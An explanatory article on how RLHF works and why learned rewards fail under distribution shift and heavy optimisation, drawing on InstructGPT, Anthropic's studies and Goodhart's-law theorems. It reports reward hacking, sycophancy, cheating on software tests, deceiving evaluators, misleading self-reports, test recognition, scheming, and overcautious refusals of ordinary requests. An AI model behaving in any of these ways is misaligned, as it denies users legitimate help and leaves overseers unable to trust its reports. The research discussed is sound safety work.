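# How reinforcement learning from human feedback fails under distribution shift and as models grow more capable

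## How models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models on goals that are hard to write down as a formula. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the original model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and developers of chat assistants have relied on versions of it since.

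The problems with RLHF begin with the predictor, which only approximates human judgement. Training can optimize the predicted score so strongly that quality falls. The model can also encounter situations that the comparisons didn't cover, and the people who made the comparisons may have been wrong. Researchers disagree about whether these problems shrink or grow as models improve, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the training procedure.

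### Supervised fine-tuning

A large language model is first trained to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest revision November 2026) gives an example from the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush but then continues into gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar, when one sentence would have been enough.

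Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the format of a good answer. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model is trained to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers trying out its models.

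In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The base policy is the fine-tuned model before any training on preferences. Drift in later stages is measured from this base policy.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Writing a good answer is slow, and judging which answer is better is usually easier, so the next stage asks people to compare responses. Ouyang's team asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the method gathers comparisons quickly. The preference data records which response in each pair the labeller preferred.

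A reward model is a network that turns these records into a scoring rule. Engineers usually take a language model, replace its last layer, and train it to output one number for a prompt and response together. The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

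Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 in A's favor predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score means only that an answer is better than the alternatives raters saw. The answer can still be wrong, and Lambert notes that in some pairs both answers are incorrect.

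Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response two points above the other and 2.13 when it scores it two points below, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict labellers' choices by splitting their labellers into five groups and training each model on four of them. The models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72% of the time, and of those in the group left out 70% of the time. Two labellers looking at the same pair of responses agreed about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choices roughly as well as another labeller would have.

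The formula also gives each response a single strength for all raters, so it loses information about how they differ. A predicted preference of 73% for A can mean either that every rater leans mildly towards A, or that a large majority is sure of A and a minority is equally sure of B.

### Optimising the policy against the score

In the last stage, the policy responds to prompts and the reward model scores the responses without human involvement. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step, with 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The score that training increases is called the proxy reward.

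Pushing it up without restraint tends to end badly, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

maximise: expected r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the base policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over responses generated by the trained policy, measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and one nat if the trained policy makes each of its typical responses about 2.7 times as likely as the base policy did. The penalty is largest for responses that the base policy would almost never produce. The coefficient λ, which many papers write as β, sets how much the divergence counts against the score.

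*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy to the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps those responses varied, because a policy trained only to maximize the score could end up producing a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the ideal policy is

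π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective, which becomes λ ln Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

The ideal policy multiplies each base probability by exp(r/λ). Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The base policy gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2.

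| λ | Factor applied to B before rescaling | New probability of B | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

With λ at 1 the policy remains undecided. With λ at 0.2 the base policy's strong preference for A has all but disappeared.

The same multiplication applies to the reward model's mistakes. If it overrates a response by one point, the ideal policy gives that response 2.7 times too much weight relative to its rivals when λ is 1, and 148 times too much when λ is 0.2. Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect more than its size. Still, a small error in the score can become a large error in behaviour, which is why researchers worry about over-optimisation, the stage at which raising the proxy reward further makes responses worse by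 the standard it is meant to represent.

The method still worked. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The training lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back in.

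### Best-of-n and direct preference optimisation

Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to optimize for a reward score than reinforcement learning. It draws n responses from a policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's parameters. Here n controls the optimization pressure, roughly as λ does above, and a larger n means more pressure. This can make a response at most n times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original policy cannot exceed ln n, which is 2.8 nats for 16 draws and 6.9 for 1,000. That limit makes best-of-n convenient for experiments. A closely related method, rejection sampling, also fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses.

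Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the ideal solution around. If the best policy for a given reward is known, the reward can be read off the policy:

r(x, y) = λ ln(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting loss depends only on the policy and the preference data. Relative to the base policy, training raises the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. The reward is implicit in the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the base policy's.

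DPO takes little compute and trains stably, and many developers have adopted it, including Meta for Llama 3. It still inherits the weaknesses of the preference data. Its loss also depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more. Lambert cites work suggesting that the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data. In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, many of them generated by earlier versions of the model or by other models. Lambert counts this among the likely reasons DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in most comparisons.

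### Preference training in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. With AI feedback, another model compares the responses, often against a written list of principles known as a constitution. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisier but less biased than AI data. A rubric breaks quality into criteria for a particular prompt, such as whether a list contains exactly the five items requested, and a model grades the response on each one. When a program can check the answer, no judge is needed. *Lecture 5*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, gives the example of adding up the primes below 20, where an answer of 77 earns a reward of 1. The lecture adds that a clean split between learned and checked rewards is rare in practice.

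The order of the stages has also changed. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a move from the single pipeline of 2022 to recipes in which developers train separate specialist models, for example in mathematics or coding, and then train one general model to match them. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten specialist models. Developers still use preference training mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness.

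### Two kinds of shift, and a problem that is not a shift

A reward model learns from one collection of prompts and responses and then scores another. A difference between the training data and the data it later scores is called a distribution shift. Tang, Chen and He (2026) distinguish two sources of this shift in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

Training itself causes policy shift. The reward model learns from comparisons of responses from earlier policies but scores responses from the current one. If raters compared only answers of two or three paragraphs, their choices barely constrain how the reward model scores a twelve-paragraph answer full of headings. If that score happens to be high, training will produce twelve-paragraph answers. The drift is systematic because optimisation moves the policy towards high scores, and it does so just as strongly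 when those scores are wrong.

Prompt shift occurs in deployment, when users bring languages, documents and problems that were rare or absent in the training data, or give the model agentic tasks, in which it acts through tools over many steps instead of replying in a chat. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data, for example, was in English. Optimisation did not select these new situations, so they are not systematically biased towards the reward model's errors. But the reward model is usually no longer used at this stage, so the policy must apply what it learned without a score to correct it.

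Tang and colleagues put both shifts into one inequality:

average error of the reward on the policy's responses ≤ C(prompt) × C(policy) × error on the training data

The last factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution it learned from. Each C equals 1 when the old and new distributions match and grows as they diverge. For the two-response example above, C(policy) is 1.5 when λ is 1, 2.7 when λ is 0.5 and 3.2 when λ is 0.2. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 on the training data and a coefficient of 2.7 allow an average error of up to about 0.14 after optimisation. The real error may be far smaller. The guarantee also depends on coverage, meaning how far the training data include the kinds of prompts and responses that occur later. If the policy writes something that the data could never have contained, the inequality does not limit the error.

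Policy shift and prompt shift need different remedies. A larger λ limits how far the policy moves but does not affect what users type. Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses addresses policy shift directly. Ouyang et al. noted that the second and third stages can alternate indefinitely to do this, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models. Addressing prompt shift requires a wider range of prompts.

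Neither remedy helps when the evaluators' judgements were wrong to begin with. An evaluator can be a paid rater, a user or another model that judges responses. Suppose raters regularly choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. A reward model that perfectly predicts their choices, on the same prompts and responses they saw, will reward the wrong answer. This error appears in the last factor of the inequality, because Tang's team measure error against the intended reward and not against the labels. Training on more comparisons from the same raters makes the reward model reproduce their mistake more accurately.

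Mistakes that raters share are more serious than random ones, which average out over many comparisons. Agreement rates cannot be used to detect shared mistakes, because raters who make the same mistake agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers could make such mistakes by misreading what customers wanted, since the labellers had not written the prompts themselves. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, may also come from a preference that raters share.

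A conventional test set detects these problems poorly. If engineers hold out a tenth of the comparisons to test the reward model, those comparisons come from the same prompts, policies and raters as the training data. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert makes a related distinction between over-optimisation and overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy earns more of the proxy reward even on new prompts, while that reward diverges from what users want. Lambert concludes that the problem is the measure, not generalisation. That is true of the policy, but the reward model may still fail to generalise to the responses the policy has learned to write, as Tang's team describe.

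### Five meanings of "scale"

Claims that RLHF becomes safer or more dangerous "with scale" can refer to quite different changes.

The simplest way to make a policy more capable is to make it larger. Ouyang et al. trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters against reward models of 6 billion, so the largest policy was almost thirty times the size of its reward model. A larger policy may do the intended work better, but it may also be better at finding responses that score well without doing that work.

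Scale can also mean a larger reward model, which might have fewer errors for the policy to find. Lambert describes an experiment that varied only the reward model's size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters, and its score served as the gold reward, the standard that a proxy reward stands in for.

InstructGPT's comparisons covered 33,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. Additional preference data improves coverage when it includes new kinds of prompts and responses. Otherwise, it mostly reduces random error.

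More optimisation means a smaller λ, a longer training run or a larger n, with the same reward model. The amount of optimisation has grown steeply. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of what it used for pretraining, and Lambert reports that by 2026 single experiments on how reinforcement learning scales could take up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Much of that effort goes into training with automatically checked rewards, where a flawed checker replaces the flawed reward model.

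Finally, a model can come to know more than its evaluators. When this happens depends on the task and the evaluators, so parameter count alone does not determine it. The same model may know more than its evaluators about contract law while they can still judge whether its reply was rude. Of the five changes, this one is the most directly related to evaluators' mistakes, and a larger reward model does not help if the labels come from the same people.

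Whether RLHF's failures shrink or grow may depend on which of these factors changes. Experiments can vary one factor at a time, but a new generation of commercial models tends to change several at once. When a fault becomes rarer from one release to the next, comparing the releases is therefore not enough to identify which change was responsible.

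## The case that the failures shrink as systems improve

Comparing two releases rarely shows which change fixed a fault, but some researchers think the overall trend is clear. The most prominent is Jan Leike, who led alignment research (work on getting AI systems to act as people intend) at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He defended a plan built on RLHF in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he said he was more optimistic than he had ever been, but insisted that the hardest part of the problem remains unsolved.

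People who hold this view accept that RLHF fails, but they expect the failures to become rarer and easier to repair as reward models, base models and methods of checking improve. The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly writes in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. He adds that alignment has not improved as fast as the stakes have risen. A fault that occurs half as often can still do more damage if people trust the model with much more.

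### Better reward models leave fewer errors to exploit

Over-optimisation happens when a policy exploits errors in the reward model's score, so a more accurate reward model should reduce it. Early evidence came from Anthropic, where Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To detect over-optimisation without paying raters for every check, they split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and used the second only to score the results. If a policy exploits a quirk that the first model learned from its half of the data, the first score rises and the second does not.

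The two scores agreed early in training, but the second later fell below the first. When the team trained small policies against equally small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter model eventually gave the results low scores. Policies of the same sizes did better when trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Larger reward models also lost less accuracy when trained on conflicting goals. The team had collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and giving the harmlessness data ten times the weight cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. In the later experiment with simulated raters that Lambert describes, larger reward models took longer to fail.

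The split test cannot reveal errors that both halves share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged. They found a likely example in a question about how Americans elect a president. The reward models strongly preferred a polished answer that claimed to have searched Google and gave the wrong number of electoral votes over one that admitted to not knowing. Researchers had written the preferred answer by hand, so it probably looked unlike anything in the training data, but a policy optimized hard enough might learn to write such answers itself. Lambert, who defends RLHF, writes that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it."

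Leike replies that nobody has to optimise that hard. He grants that every measure fails if optimised without limit, but argues that developers can use a good one for a while and then replace it. His argument therefore depends on developers noticing in time that a reward model is no longer reliable, and on having better data to train the next one.

### Fresh comparisons keep the shift small

Bai's team thought their reward models became unreliable at high scores because the training data contained few responses that good, so they collected more. Roughly every week, they had raters compare responses from their best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. The KL penalty did little to limit drift in these runs. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even a divergence of 100 nats lowered a policy's reward by only a tenth of a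 point.

The models trained this way beat earlier ones, but they also had more data and better settings. To isolate the effect of the data's composition, the team compared two policies with identical settings, each of which learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons covered only early models' responses. The second's were drawn equally from early models, from responses selected by best-of-n, and from policies that had already been through RLHF. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, showing that the composition of the data had made the difference.

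Collecting new data gets harder as the policy improves. The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time for early models' responses, 70% for the best-of-n responses and 67% for the latest policies' responses, where guessing would score 50%. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart, and as a reason to expect more from continued rounds. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which limits what the reward model can learn from new comparisons. Bai and colleagues partly offset this by showing raters several versions of the policy at once, but the improvement raters reported still did not match what the reward models had predicted.

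Leike warned in 2022 that a policy could change its own situation faster than developers update the reward model. New comparisons also don't help with prompts that only users will think of. He argues that developers should rely on generalisation as little as possible. He writes that they are "flying blind" once they stop evaluating what a system does, so they should keep supervising it after deployment, with some chance of checking anything a highly capable system does. This position is more demanding than the claim that reward models generalise well, because it requires evaluators who can tell good work from bad for as long as the system is in use.

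### Pretraining has already taught the model what people want

Leike wrote that language models "come preloaded with a lot of humanity's knowledge", including knowledge of what people prefer. Researchers had once expected the most capable AI systems to be agents trained from scratch on games, with no knowledge of human values. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly says that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. If so, preference training only has to select among things the model has already learned, and a better base model should need less feedback.

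InstructGPT was the first strong evidence for this. By Leike's rough count it took 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, few enough for people to have rated every episode by hand. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computation that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. What the model learned also carried over to people and tasks outside the training data:

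- Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, although both groups came from the same hiring firms.
- Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, yet the model could answer questions about code and follow some instructions in other languages. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The team did not measure this ability, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.
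- On tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, against 41% for GPT-3.

Bai and colleagues found that preference training lowered small models' scores on standard language tests. In models of 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores when the prompt contained no worked examples and left them unchanged when the prompt included some. They found the same pattern in models specialised in Python, although the raters had supplied almost no comparisons about code. They concluded that "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", one that grows with the rest. Two details weaken that conclusion. Nearly all the comparisons came from the responses of 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited large models best. A well-chosen prompt also improved the code model slightly more than preference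 training did, which suggests that the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

A pattern in the training curves fits that reading. For much of training, the gain in reward was proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence. Small adjustments to a policy would produce this relationship. The divergence has its minimum of zero at the base policy, so it grows with the square of a small change. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change because the base policy had not yet been optimised for reward. Bai's team conjectured that training in this range concentrates the model on behaviours it already has.

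Around 2023 many critics dismissed RLHF as shallow, "just style transfer" that changes how answers look. Lambert replies that in well-run open projects such as Tülu 3, the preference stage also improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Those gains show that preference training can add something useful, but they don't resolve Bai and colleagues' worry that training may align their own models only "on the surface". For example, the trained models' gender associations closely tracked those of the models they started from. InstructGPT also accepted a false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories. Ouyang's team attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, which is a gap in the training data's coverage.

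Harmful behavior is also easy to select, and a model that needs little feedback will learn quickly from bad feedback too. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did, and Leike concedes that Anthropic could quite easily make a malicious version of its Claude models.

### Judging an answer is easier than producing it

Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If that holds, people can supervise work they could not do themselves. Football fans can see who is winning, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). Separate committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept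 a paper, more often than OpenAI's labellers typically agreed on which response was better.

AI can widen this advantage. Leike cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws. His longer-term plan, recursive reward modelling, uses RLHF to train assistants that help people judge harder tasks, then uses those judgements to train the next system. Barak argues that something similar already works. He thinks people alone can no longer supervise models reliably, but that alignment has kept improving, partly because developers can use models to monitor other models, which he credits to the absence of significant scheming or collusion among them.

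The NeurIPS figures show that reviewers agree, but not that they are right. Leike himself lists cases where judging is harder than producing, such as detecting a forged signature or telling whether a food supplement works. Answers designed to deceive are even harder to judge. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. AI help is also limited because, as a reader noted in reply to the 2026 essay, closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so one may not catch another's. For RLHF, Bai and colleagues saw that once errors become subtle enough, raters stop penalising them, and the model's incentives may no longer match what people want.

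Leike does not dispute this. "At some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators," he wrote in 2022. But he argues that the method only has to work long enough to produce an AI system that does alignment research about as well as people do. Researchers in that field can read and check the system's work, and he says they should discard any part it cannot justify and accept the loss.

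This is the weakest of the five arguments because progress has been slow where it matters most. Leike reports that Anthropic devoted much of its 2025 research on supervision to hard tasks without clear right answers and made little headway. He calls today's alignment work "easy mode" because people can still understand what models write.

### Developers have traced faults and corrected them

Developers have been repairing these failures since the first assistants. At one stage, Bai's models told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure. The team traced this to raters having picked the more harmful of two responses, which taught the models what to avoid but not what a good reply to a sensitive question looked like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed it. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, on the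 grounds that harming living beings is wrong. Lambert blames an overly cautious period of development more than RLHF itself, and says such complaints faded quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after release because the model endorsed almost anything users said. It traced the fault to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In a 2026 essay, Leike recalls that several early models cheated on software tests or deceived people in evaluations as laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning. He wrote an internal memo about his growing worry, which he now says "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment with an AI auditor that tries to provoke misconduct and a second model that judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and OpenAI's and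 Google's models also improved. Relatively simple additions to the training data cut harmful actions by models working as agents to "essentially 0". In 2026 Anthropic also had AI agents devise training methods. The best method reduced failures such as deception and sycophancy, preserved capability, and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

These results show that developers can repair a fault they have found. They are weaker evidence about RLHF in particular, since the repairs also used written examples and synthetic data, and they do not reveal faults that nobody has looked for. OpenAI's tests before release missed GPT-4o's flattery, and ordinary users in trials preferred the new version. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 producing extremely misleading reports of their work on very hard tasks, which are the hardest to check.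 In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken during evaluations and internal use.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests. The finished model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less, so Leike thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement. He also argues that developers can update their safeguards against future faults with each new model, because capabilities advance in steps. His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that most current models are well aligned but remains very worried about later ones, as he explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

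### Evidence that would count against the view

A worsening trend would count against this view more than a single new fault, which its holders expect. Developers usually enlarge the policy and the reward model together, so the case for better reward models would be weaker if larger pairs began to over-optimise sooner. The case for fresh comparisons would be weaker if repeated rounds raised the reward while independent judges saw no improvement. If larger models needed more feedback to learn the same behaviour, or lost it more often in unfamiliar situations, pretraining would be helping less than Leike supposes.

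The critical test for judging is whether raters with AI help accept more wrong answers as the model they are judging becomes stronger. Leike's own report of slow progress on hard tasks is already some evidence against his view, though it shows a method failing to improve, not supervision getting worse.

Scheming, in which a model hides its aims to pursue them later, would do the most damage. Barak points out that models already know a lot about their situation, so if they began to scheme, developers would find it hard even to measure their alignment. Falling failure rates in audits could then mean that models had got better at hiding their faults.

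## The case that any learned reward fails under enough optimisation

Leike grants that every measure fails if developers optimise it without limit, and Lambert thinks the same of any proxy. Several groups have tried to prove this. Their theorems mostly treat the reward model as fixed and flawed. As optimisation increases, quality may keep rising indefinitely, level off, sink back to the base policy's level or drop below it, depending on the kind of error in the reward model.

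### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together:

- In the regressional form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
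- In the extremal form, selection reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings are a poor guide to the damage from the worst storms.
- In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades has taught them nothing.
- In the adversarial form, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. The usual story is of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras to kill.

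RLHF can suffer from all four forms. The causal form can occur if careful answers in the preference data happen to be longer. The reward model may then learn to score length, and a policy that pads its answers gets a higher reward without making them more careful. The adversarial form requires an agent with its own aims, such as a contractor who plants misleading comparisons or a model that schemes. Most of the theorems concern the other two forms.

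### When the error is only noise

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error. Across the base policy's responses, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 could come from high quality, a lucky error or some of each. Because the two vary equally, the best guess is that each contributed 2. In general,

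expected quality = score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

If the error had four times the variance of quality, only a fifth of any gain in score would reflect a gain in quality. The fraction is never negative, though, so a higher score always means higher expected quality.

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect. With equal variances, the best of 16 responses has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25, while the best of 1,000 has averages of 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality widens, but the responses still improve.

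The penalised objective splits the gain in the same way. Its ideal policy raises the average score by 2/λ and average quality by 1/λ, at a divergence of 1/λ² nats. At 4 nats, the score has risen by 4 and quality by 2. With a perfect reward model, quality would have risen by 2.8 at the same divergence, so noise removes about 30% of the possible quality gain, but optimisation never makes responses worse on average. Both gains grow with the square root of the divergence, as the reward did for much of training in Bai's experiments.

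Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from its goal at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat because a developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. Discounting every score by half corrects the forecast of quality but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Discounting changes which response is chosen only when some scores are noisier than others, for instance because the reward model was trained on few comparisons in a particular language.

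The reassuring result depends on the error being independent of quality and on very large errors being extremely rare. Over-optimisation becomes possible when either assumption fails.

### When the policy leaves the range of the data

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to the extremal form. Either the true relationship changes beyond some point, or the learned relationship was always too simple and its flaws did not show in the data. As an example of the second, suppose the quality of an answer with x paragraphs is x − x²/12, and raters have compared only answers of one to three paragraphs. A reward model that can represent only straight lines would learn roughly 0.25 + 0.67x.

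| Paragraphs | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 4.25 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 8.25 |

Up to three paragraphs, score and quality never differ by more than 0.08, so held-out comparisons would make the reward model look excellent. Optimisation still improves answers between three and six paragraphs, so a developer who checked the policy at five would find nothing wrong. Beyond six, each added paragraph raises the score but lowers the quality, and a twelve-paragraph answer is no better than a blank page. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

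More data of the same kind would not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for reward models that cannot exactly represent what raters want. Given unlimited comparisons of the base policy's responses, such a model converges on its best approximation for those responses. Once training has changed the policy, the best approximation for the new responses is generally different. In the example, a million more comparisons of short answers would produce the same rising line, but the best line for answers of six to twelve paragraphs falls by half a point per paragraph. Training therefore follows the wrong gradient and may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and optimisation.

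The proof does not show how large the loss is. A reward model flexible enough to represent the curve could have recovered it from short answers alone, given enough of them. So the result is compatible with larger reward models having smaller errors, as the optimists expect.

Ackermann and colleagues also offer a partial remedy that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those whose responses the policy is now more likely to write. If both responses in a pair have become ten times as likely, the pair counts a hundred times as much. Retraining after every update would take too much computation, so they do it at intervals. Their method outperformed standard PPO and DPO on a summarising task and a chat task. However, it can only reweight the existing comparisons. If only three out of thousands involve long answers, those three will largely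 determine how the reward model scores length, and the theoretical bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

### Why a harmless proxy is so rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined when a developer could accept an imperfect proxy and still be sure that its errors do no harm. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

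One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen never reverses the owner's preference between two outcomes. If the proxy leaves out the bedroom as well, it becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner prefers the latter.

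The robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A language model assigns probabilities to responses, and that extra freedom makes harmless errors almost impossible. Take a prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the responses correctly. A policy that always gives B earns a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 4, whereas one that tosses a coin between A and C averages 5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

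Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of proxy avoid such reversals. The first orders every policy exactly as the true reward does, and the second gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training. This is because expected reward is a weighted average. Always giving B is worth as much as a mixture of 60% A and 40% C by the true reward, but as much as 40% A and 60% C by the proxy. Any mixture between those two, such as the coin toss, scores higher than B on one measure and lower on the other. To rule out reversals, the two percentages must agree for every policy, so the proxy must match the true reward in the relative sizes of the gaps between responses as well as their order.

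The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that has room for small changes in every direction. It still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy. But if the policy must come from a finite list, there is always some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very demanding and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A single reversal, however small or unlikely to arise in training, makes a proxy hackable. Many reversals also involve behaviour that is good by the true reward but scores badly on the proxy, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. Optimising the proxy does not steer training towards such behaviour.

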